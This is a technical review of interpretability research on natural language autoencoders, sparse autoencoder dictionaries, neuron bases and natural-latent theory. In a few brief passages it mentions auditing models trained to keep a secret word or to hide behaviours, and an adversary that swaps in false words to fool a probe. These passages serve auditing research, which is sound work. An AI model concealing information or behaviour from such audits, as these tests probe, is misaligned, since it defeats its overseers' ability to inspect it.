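Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, which gives one bit of information. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best expected error is 2 with or without the explanation.

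Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

$$x = a h + b \epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ set how much of the activation remains visible. The reconstructor has to estimate the noise. If the true direction is east and the noisy copy lies between east and north, the explanation "east or west" rules out north and makes the task easier. The verbalizer's reward is the negative of the error, summed over many noise levels. In the compass example, the explanation raises Flow-NLA's reward by about $\ln 2$, which is the missing bit.

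This reward is closer to a description length than the old one was. It approximates how probable the activation is given the explanation, and therefore how many more bits it would take to specify the activation. It doesn't penalize the length of the explanation.

The next table compares standard training with Flow-NLA. Classification measures how accurately another model answers questions about the text using only the explanation.

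| Model | Classification, standard / Flow | False or unsupported claims, standard / Flow | Writing defects per explanation, standard / Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% / 80.3% | 83.7% / 71.9% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% / 83.8% | 77.8% / 60.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 77.5% / 78.4% | 81.3% / 72.8% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness and reduced errors for all three models, although predictions of whether Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell from 73.6 to 69.6. Most claims were still false or unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly kept errors from increasing during training, so those already present after the warm start largely remained. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could still favour unsupported wording. The compass example shows why the old reward missed some information, but not why adding that information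 should make the text more truthful.

### Rewarding true claims directly

A simpler repair is to check claims during training. The researcher who had replaced the details in explanations added a reward for names and numbers that appeared in the original text. Over 800 further steps, the share of names and numbers found in the text rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. The false details were therefore not necessary for that FVE, and the original reward had not favored true ones.

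This reward was also the measure of success, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. A correct name can appear in a false sentence, too. But ten language-model judges chose the new explanations 84% of the time, whereas they had chosen explanations from after ordinary reinforcement learning over earlier ones only 55% of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to fact-check each explanation against the text so far and several continuations the target model might write. When they used this check as a reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, mainly because the explanations became vaguer. For an announcement by a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA invented links to Berkeley and to Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward described an academic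 event in a "likely university setting", which is true but much too broad.

The researchers had more success when they applied the reward for only 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the NLA less often detected concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

The fact-checker ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. Those claims could improve only as a side effect of learning to be accurate about the text. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision based on the text may also pull explanations away from what the activation contains. A verbalizer could earn full reward under such supervision by summarising the input well.

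### Training the model to be easier to explain

Dingeto's repair changes the model under study. During the model's own training, simple linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count against the model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and $w$ sets how much the second matters. The model can lower the total loss by storing the chosen facts where a linear probe can find them. Dingeto calls this method RECAP and tested it with new probes that were not used in training.

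It worked almost perfectly in the artificial setting. Explanations from new NLAs gave the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, probes could reliably read 64 chosen words, with little or no measurable loss in the model's ability to predict text. The verbalizer improved less, with 44% of the words it reported actually appearing in the text, compared with 6% for an NLA of the ordinary model.

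The probes are therefore more useful than the explanations and can be used to check them. Dingeto found that a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it, where chance is 50%. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that replaced true words with false ones, choosing the replacements that lowered the reconstruction score least. The RECAP probe still ranked true claims higher 95% of the time, while the probe without RECAP fell to chance.

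These gains apply only to facts that someone chose in advance. For other words, RECAP probes did no better than ordinary ones. The method also can't help with a finished model unless developers train it further. And it provides no evidence that models have human concepts on their own, because the researcher put the concepts there. It may not even create latent concepts in the full sense. Pythia represented the stored facts but made little use of them, since changing them hardly affected its behaviour.

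### More layers and longer training

A standard NLA reads one layer at one token, so it can miss information stored elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing gave the Qwen3-8B verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier positions, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. Combined with the brief factuality reward, this version beat the standard one on most of their tests. The extra layers particularly helped with concepts injected early in the network and with some models trained to keep a secret word.

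Tests on Qwen provide some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal information missing from a model's answers. Qwen had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all 32 phrasings of the question, its guesses were more accurate from NLA explanations than from the text. The verbalizer's only input is activations, so they must have contained the information about each document, although the words for it may have come from the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the same test would show little about a stronger model.

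Other tests improved less. In one, Qwen saw 30 examples in which a black square marked the correct option, then answered a multiple-choice question in which the square marked a wrong one. The researchers tested whether the NLA's explanations showed if the square had caused a wrong answer. They determined whether it had by removing the square and asking again. Neither the changes to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 steps helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour.

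Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, scores for naming a plausible solution method in maths problems and for identifying a book's period fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. This was the average pattern over 12 runs. Bazzani and Mossing think details that help reconstruction more, such as exact wording, may replace useful information.

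A variant that read 12 consecutive positions shows how this could happen. Its explanations contained copied runs of text averaging 11 tokens, compared with 3 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. The copying had not yet lowered the variant's scores on the other tests, but much of the FVE could be achieved without describing the activation. A developer who used FVE to decide when to stop would train past the point where the explanations were most useful for some audits.

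## Whether sparse dictionaries find one set of concepts

Sparse autoencoders also learn to rebuild activations, but the encoder passes the decoder the strengths of a few dictionary entries instead of a text. Many researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one concept and that the whole dictionary would list everything a layer represents. This would require the activations to determine a single dictionary. If two different dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, the set of concepts researchers find depends on how they trained the autoencoder.

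### The loss

For an activation $h$, the encoder computes the strengths $z$, and the decoder uses them to add up dictionary entries:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry, a direction in the space of activations. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero and leaves none negative. The standard loss is

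$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error an extra unit of strength must save. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each token, as predictive concept decoders do.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. This is because, under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap only slightly. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at once.

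### Few active entries can take many bits

The number of active entries leaves out the cost of saying which ones they are. Picking one entry from a dictionary of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore treat a sparse autoencoder as a two-part code, in which the dictionary plays the role of the definition. If $L_0$ entries are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, then

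$$\text{bits per token} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

They compare a published dictionary for GPT-2 with two extremes, using 7 bits for each strength.

| Encoding | Numbers sent | Entries to choose from | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Published dictionary | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

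The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The published dictionary takes the fewest bits with either figure. The comparison favours it somewhat, though, because it recovers only 93% of the variance while the others recover all of it.

Suppose someone trained a dictionary of a million entries for the same activations. Each active entry would take 27 bits instead of about 22. With 60 active entries, this dictionary would be sparser than the published one but take more bits, 1,616 per token. It would save bits only with 52 or fewer active entries.

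The formula also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. This makes little difference for the published dictionary, whose 19.2 million numbers would take about 134 million bits at the same precision. A saving of 3,971 bits per token offsets that after about 34,000 tokens. But the omission matters for a dictionary with an entry for every possible text, which would be too large to write down.

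Ayonrinde and colleagues choose a dictionary size by training autoencoders of several sizes to the same reconstruction error and keeping the one that takes the fewest bits. They tried this on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries with many active entries consisted of dots and fragments, and very large ones came close to memorising whole digits. The dictionary that took the fewest bits was in between, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. A person might well describe digits in the same way, but the researchers did not test this with people. They also did not use the method to choose a dictionary for a language model.

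### Splitting a concept as the dictionary grows

Larger dictionaries often replace a general entry with several specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "math". This feature splitting can reveal a real distinction, but it can also produce dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues explain it with two yes-or-no properties. If 10% of texts are medical and 10% are legal, for example, a dictionary could have one entry for each subject and add the two together for a text that is both. Or it could have three entries, "medical only", "legal only" and "medical and legal", with at most one active at a time. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well. An entry that is active with probability $p$ takes $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average, ignoring its strength, which gives the following totals.

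| Texts that are both | Average active entries, two / three in dictionary | Bits, two / three in dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.938 / 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.938 / 0.859 |

Splitting always lowers the number of active entries, so a sparsity penalty favours it even when the two subjects overlap only by chance, as in the first row. But splitting lowers the number of bits only when the combination is common enough to justify its own entry.

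### How sparsity hides a general concept

A more harmful kind of splitting occurs when one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an entry for "short" can include the direction for "starts with S", and the general "starts with S" entry can then stay inactive on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

They reproduced it with artificial activations. A general feature with direction $f_0$ was active 25% of the time. A specific feature with direction $f_1$ was active 5% of the time, and only when the general one was too. The autoencoder learned one entry with direction $f_0$, which was active only when the specific feature was absent, and another with the combined direction $f_0 + f_1$. One would expect it to learn $f_0$ and $f_1$ instead.

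| | Expected dictionary | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| General entry active | 25% | 20% |
| Specific entry active | 5% | 5% |
| Average active entries | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of strengths | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Error with perfect recovery of strengths | 0 | 0 |
| Bits, coding each entry separately | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Summing the strengths assumes that every entry has length 1, so the combined direction needs a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which gives $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 = 0.27$. Absorption lowers the penalty without adding any error, so training moves towards it.

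Counting bits instead of active entries does not fix this, as the last row shows. A different kind of code does. It records whether the general concept is present and, only if it is, whether the specific one is too. That code needs 0.99 bits, fewer than either dictionary, and keeps the general concept whole. Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same argument with "animal" and "bird", and suggest arranging entries in trees. Absorption therefore results partly from forcing concepts into a flat list.

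In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not respond to "short". An entry for the word "short" responded instead. Switching off the "short" entry strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but not after the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that entry. They call it absorption when a specific entry takes over from a general one in this way. They found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

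"Starts with S" is a short description of the general entry, and it names a distinction the model does represent, since a linear probe can find it. But an accurate description of the entry would have to add a list of exceptions, which are an artefact of the scoring rule.

### Different sizes and different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that dictionaries do not reveal a fixed set of concepts. If they did, a larger dictionary should contain the entries of a smaller one and add some that it missed. Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that the smaller ones do miss things. But they also trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary and found that many were combinations of entries from a smaller one. Adding entries therefore makes a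 dictionary more complete without making its entries more basic. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

Dictionaries of the same size also vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and matched the entries of each pair one to one. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their entries, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in an average dictionary appeared in none of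 the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Entries that more seeds shared had better descriptions on average, but a high score for one entry is weak evidence that another run would find it.

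Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or had more active entries, and more when they were trained longer. Autoencoders with the standard sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies had reported overlaps above 90% for GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and the standard penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each entry reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, and most entries appeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions were compared.

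Removing stable entries damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number roughly offset the unstable entries being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable entries and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. GPT-5 identified whether an entry was stable with 88% accuracy from its description alone. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the most stable entries of many runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Some entries are therefore worth keeping despite seed dependence, and retraining is a practical way to find them.

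They also found that the unstable entries of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, so two dictionaries can share the region and still divide it into very different concepts.

### Dictionaries with random parts

An entry may have a good description even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of these autoencoders' entries scored about as well on fuzzing as descriptions for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token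 received new random numbers every time it occurred.

The descriptions for random models can be accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an entry can reliably respond to that word. The concept then comes from the text and the tokenizer, not from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found a difference that did not show up in the scores. In later layers, entries for the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens than entries for the random models, which still responded to only one or a few. A test for learned concepts should therefore measure both how well an entry's description fits and how abstract the entry is.

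In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put the random numbers in the dictionary instead. In one version they fixed every entry at its random starting direction, and in another they kept each entry's similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted (ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90), 0.69 for picking out known concepts (ordinary, 0.72), and 0.73 for editing the model's output about a fact (ordinary, 0.72).

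But an entry with a similarity of 0.8 to its start also has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the start, which training can set freely. If two runs start an entry in perpendicular directions and then learn the same component, the finished entries have a similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a seed study would count them as different concepts. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the entries of ordinary dictionaries also stay near their starting directions. Some of the seed dependence may be a trace of the starting point, like the synonyms of "accurate" that Gemma gave for an invented word. This explanation would fit the finding that longer training made Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries more alike.

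### When activations determine their concepts

No method can recover the order or scale of the dictionary's entries, because the encoder can compensate for a change in either. At best, a method recovers the entries up to relabelling, meaning that every run finds the same directions but may number and scale them differently.

Sparse coding theory gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ concept directions, each multiplied by a strength, and every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. Then each activation has only one such list of strengths. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. By a standard theorem, the dictionary is also unique up to relabelling if the data contain enough examples of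 enough different combinations of concepts.

Real concepts break these conditions. When one concept implies another, the specific one never occurs without the general one, so some combinations are missing, which makes absorption possible. Real dictionaries also leave part of the activation unexplained, and many different dictionaries may recover 70% or 90% of the variance even if only one could recover all of it.

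A concept may also need more than one direction. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. A dictionary with entries for midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00 can rebuild any point exactly as a weighted sum of two neighbouring entries. A dictionary with entries for 3:00, 9:00, 15:00 and 21:00 can do the same. If all times are equally common, the two dictionaries have the same loss. The entries in each would get sensible descriptions, such as "around noon" or "mid-morning", and nothing in the activations favours one set over the other. In an artificial setting, Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that autoencoders recovered the space containing a group of features but not the individual features.

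Even when the conditions hold, the search may not find the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Sets of 40 such directions are almost certain to be independent, so the data nearly meet the requirement. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mainly the most frequent ones.

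*Concept Component Analysis* treats an activation as roughly a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of hidden variables, which leaves a similar gap. The mixture does not determine its parts, because multiplying them by any invertible matrix and adjusting the mixing weights to compensate gives the same activation. Selecting one set of parts requires another assumption, such as sparsity or independence.

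Recent proposals rest on different assumptions. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, Fel and colleagues (2025) tie each entry to typical points in the data, while Wang and colleagues (2025) order the entries and require longer and longer initial parts of the list to rebuild the activation. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that concepts with several dimensions can have several valid dictionaries, so runs with different seeds should be expected to disagree. An extra rule can make runs more consistent, but they may agree because they share that rule.

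### Individual neurons as the unit

MLP neurons avoid part of this problem because they are built into the model. Unlike the residual stream, you can't generally rotate them without changing the output, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Finding them doesn't require choosing a seed, dictionary size or sparsity penalty. Anthropic (2023) argued for learned dictionaries instead. Its evidence against neurons included one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

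In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but a person who saw only the first and last would probably call them unrelated, and it is hard to write a short description of all three without explaining the neuron's history.

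The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on a larger Qwen model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire with 95% accuracy, though only against random text, which is an easy comparison. Activations simulated from a description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, which is stronger evidence. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

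Descriptions of what a neuron adds to the residual stream may be shorter than descriptions of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it have little in common, and an automated description of them never mentions John. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

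It is less clear how short an explanation in terms of neurons would be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Just specifying which 286,000 are active would take about a million bits per token. Arora and colleagues could control a model's behaviour on a grammar task with only about a hundred neurons, but that circuit only had to account for one behaviour, not every prediction the model makes. The reply did not test the 90% estimate.

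The consequences for learned dictionaries depend on which part of the model they describe. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress concepts in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons. If so, a dictionary of MLP neurons adds choices of seed and size for little benefit, while the residual stream still needs to be decomposed. Chanin, Gerasimov, Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues all found these problems in dictionaries trained on the residual stream, so MLP neurons with single meanings would not solve them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, continue to treat neurons as having several meanings, and add that even perfect features would have misleading connections between them because every feature has to pass through the same narrow residual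 stream.

Neurons can be used for some of the tasks people train dictionaries for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering models with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, and that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours, though they are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could still depend on the seed used to train the model. Testing this would require retraining the model, which takes far more compute than retraining a dictionary.

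## Why the shortest explanation might, or might not, be the human one

Two sparse dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well using different concepts. People and language models both have to summarise the world, and they too could use different concepts to do it. Some theorists expect them to share many concepts anyway, because the world has structure that any efficient description must include. Others object that how efficient a description is depends on the language it is written in, and that the shortest way for a model to answer questions may be to predict what a person would say.

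### Variables that different minds should share

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes a world small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools. Three more coins then pick one word each, either "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools.

The topic is what John Wentworth and David Lorell call a natural latent of the three words, because it meets two conditions. Mediation means that knowing the topic makes the words independent, so that seeing "cat" in first place tells you nothing more about the second word. Redundancy means that you can work out the topic from any one of the words. For a variable $\Lambda$ and parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the exact conditions are

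$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\Lambda \mid x_i) = 0 \text{ for every } i$$

where $H(\Lambda \mid x_i)$ is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone $\Lambda$ if they already know $x_i$. A weaker form of redundancy only requires that you can still recover $\Lambda$ after losing any one part.

Both conditions are needed. Knowing the topic and the first word also makes the words independent, but this pair fails redundancy because the third word isn't enough to recover the first. A constant satisfies redundancy but leaves the words dependent on each other.

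Now suppose one agent describes a two-part system with a variable $\Lambda$ and another agent uses $\Lambda'$. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(x_1; x_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid x_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid x_2)$$

where $I(x_1; x_2 \mid \Lambda)$ is the information, in bits, that the parts give about each other to someone who already knows $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ mediates exactly and $\Lambda'$ is exactly redundant, the right-hand side is zero, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. This is because the two parts are independent given $\Lambda$, and a quantity that you can compute from either of two independent things can't vary. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the agents can translate between them. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up.

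*Natural Latents* (2025) shows that, for agents that make the same predictions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a translation. It also suggests why real systems might use such variables. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that can pass along only a little information should tend to store it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it.

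In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell ran the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on about 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run reduced the uncertainty about its cluster in the other from 1.57 bits to 0.22. The theory predicted at most 0.37 bits of remaining uncertainty in one direction and 0.44 in the other.

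The clusters therefore depended only slightly on the starting point. But the program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation held by construction. The two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to allow for that. They compared the runs with each other, not with the species botanists recognise.

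### Two ideal compressors in a bar

The same reasoning works with description lengths instead of probabilities. A customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and says, "One of those, please." The bartender points to a picture to check, then serves a drink of the kind the customer expected. But the customer might have meant anything blue, and the bartender might have taken the request to mean anything with 10% alcohol. Suppose both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that favour the shortest programs that reproduce what they have seen. How could they agree on a kind of drink after so few examples?

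Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed computer print $x$, and $K(y \mid x)$ the length of the shortest one that prints $y$ when it receives $x$ as input. Each $x_i$ is a detailed record of one drink. An agent splits its description into a shared part $\Lambda$ and a private part $\phi_i$ for each drink, so that $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$ together produce $x_i$. The two conditions become

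$$|\Lambda| + \sum_i |\phi_i| \le K(x_1, \dots, x_n) + \epsilon \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$|\Lambda| + |\phi_i| \le K(x_i) + \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

where the vertical bars stand for length in bits. Mediation requires the whole description to be nearly the shortest for all the drinks together, and redundancy requires the relevant pieces to be nearly the shortest for each drink alone.

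For example, suppose eight records each contain the same million random bits followed by a million of their own. If $\Lambda$ is the shared million, describing all eight records takes 9 million bits and describing any one takes 2 million, both about as short as possible. Leaving shared bits out of $\Lambda$ would require repeating them in all eight private parts. Adding one record's private bits to $\Lambda$ would make the description of every other record longer than necessary.

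The theorem is that if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then

$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O\big(\epsilon + \log K(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

where $O$ allows for a constant factor. If the customer's and the bartender's shared parts both satisfy both conditions, a short program converts either one into the other. The bartender can then combine the shared part with new private details, and the customer will recognise the result as the right kind of drink.

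When there are several kinds of drink, the two must also sort them the same way. Suppose drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one natural latent, 3 and 4 another, and 6 and 8 a third, and that drinks in different groups share no information. Then there is only one way to sort them, because any two drinks that share information must go together.

This is a demanding requirement. Beer and wine share information, since both are alcoholic liquids that come in glasses. The groups separate only if the customer and the bartender already know what drinks have in common and leave it out of the comparison. They also have to divide the scene into individual drinks in the same way, see every drink, and use similar computers. Most sets of strings have no natural latent, because some information is usually common to a few members but not to all.

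Approximation weakens the result further, because the records must be long enough to make the logarithm and the hidden constants small by comparison. A complete physical record of a drink may be long enough. But the definitions of the invented word in the earlier example took only 20 to 110 bits, so an error term of a few hundred bits would allow two of them to have nothing in common.

Even a perfect version of the argument from compression would show only that two near-optimal compressors of the same data agree. It would apply to people only if their concepts are also close to optimal, which researchers can partly measure. People also group things by what matters to them. For example, "edible" is useful to anyone who has to eat, whether or not it shortens a description of the world.

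### Making many questions cheap to answer

A short description can also be hard to use. Even if a compressed file is as short as possible, someone who wants one fact from it usually has to unpack the whole file. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed condensation, a theory of efficient codes in which efficiency depends on the effort of looking things up instead of total length.

In *Condensation* (2025), Demski explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Information relevant to several questions should go in its own notebook, because otherwise the clerk has to fetch it several times for a visitor who asks them all. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski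 calls the result "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the code is enough for a typical question.

More formally, let $L_A$ be the variable stored for the set of questions $A$. The cost of answering a set of questions $B$ is

$$\text{cost}(B) = \sum_{A \cap B \neq \emptyset} H(L_A \mid L_{\supsetneq A}) \ \ge\ H(X_B)$$

where $L_{\supsetneq A}$ stands for the variables stored for larger sets that contain $A$, and $X_B$ for the answers. No code can cost less than the entropy of the answers. In a perfect condensation, the cost equals this minimum for every possible $B$.

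Kirchner's example of animals and tools shows how this differs from plain compression. The questions are what each of the three words is, and the table gives the number of bits one has to look up in each code to answer them.

| Code | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
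| Topic stored for all three words, plus one bit per word | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The compressed file and the code with a shared topic both take four bits in total, so a search that minimises length alone cannot distinguish them. Only the code with a shared topic needs the fewest bits for every question.

Eisenstat proved that two codes that both do this well enough must contain matching concepts. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* what "matching" means for perfect condensations. The variable stored for a set of questions, together with the variables stored for all larger sets containing that set, determines the corresponding variables in the other code, and vice versa. They also show that any natural latent gives a simple condensation, and that the agreement between natural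 latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

The variables in a bundle don't have to match one by one. In the code with a shared topic, the extra bit for a word could be 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw", or it could be 0 for "cat" and "saw" and 1 for "dog" and "hammer". Both codes are perfect, and in each, the topic and the extra bit together identify the word. But without the topic, the extra bit in one code reveals nothing about the extra bit in the other, and nobody has a concept that covers cats and saws but not dogs and hammers. The theorem therefore supports the topic and the words as shared concepts, but not either definition of the extra bit. A researcher who described that bit alone might mistake an arbitrary convention for a strange machine concept.

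Perfect condensation is rare, because every variable has to be recoverable from any single answer it contributes to. When the questions are about individual tosses of a biased coin, for example, you can infer very little about the bias from one toss. Gillen and Chiang's example of 36 points in four clusters comes closer, since a single point gives a fair idea of where its cluster's centre is. In such cases, some information about one concept ends up in neighbouring concepts, and the guarantee applies only to a slightly larger group of concepts.

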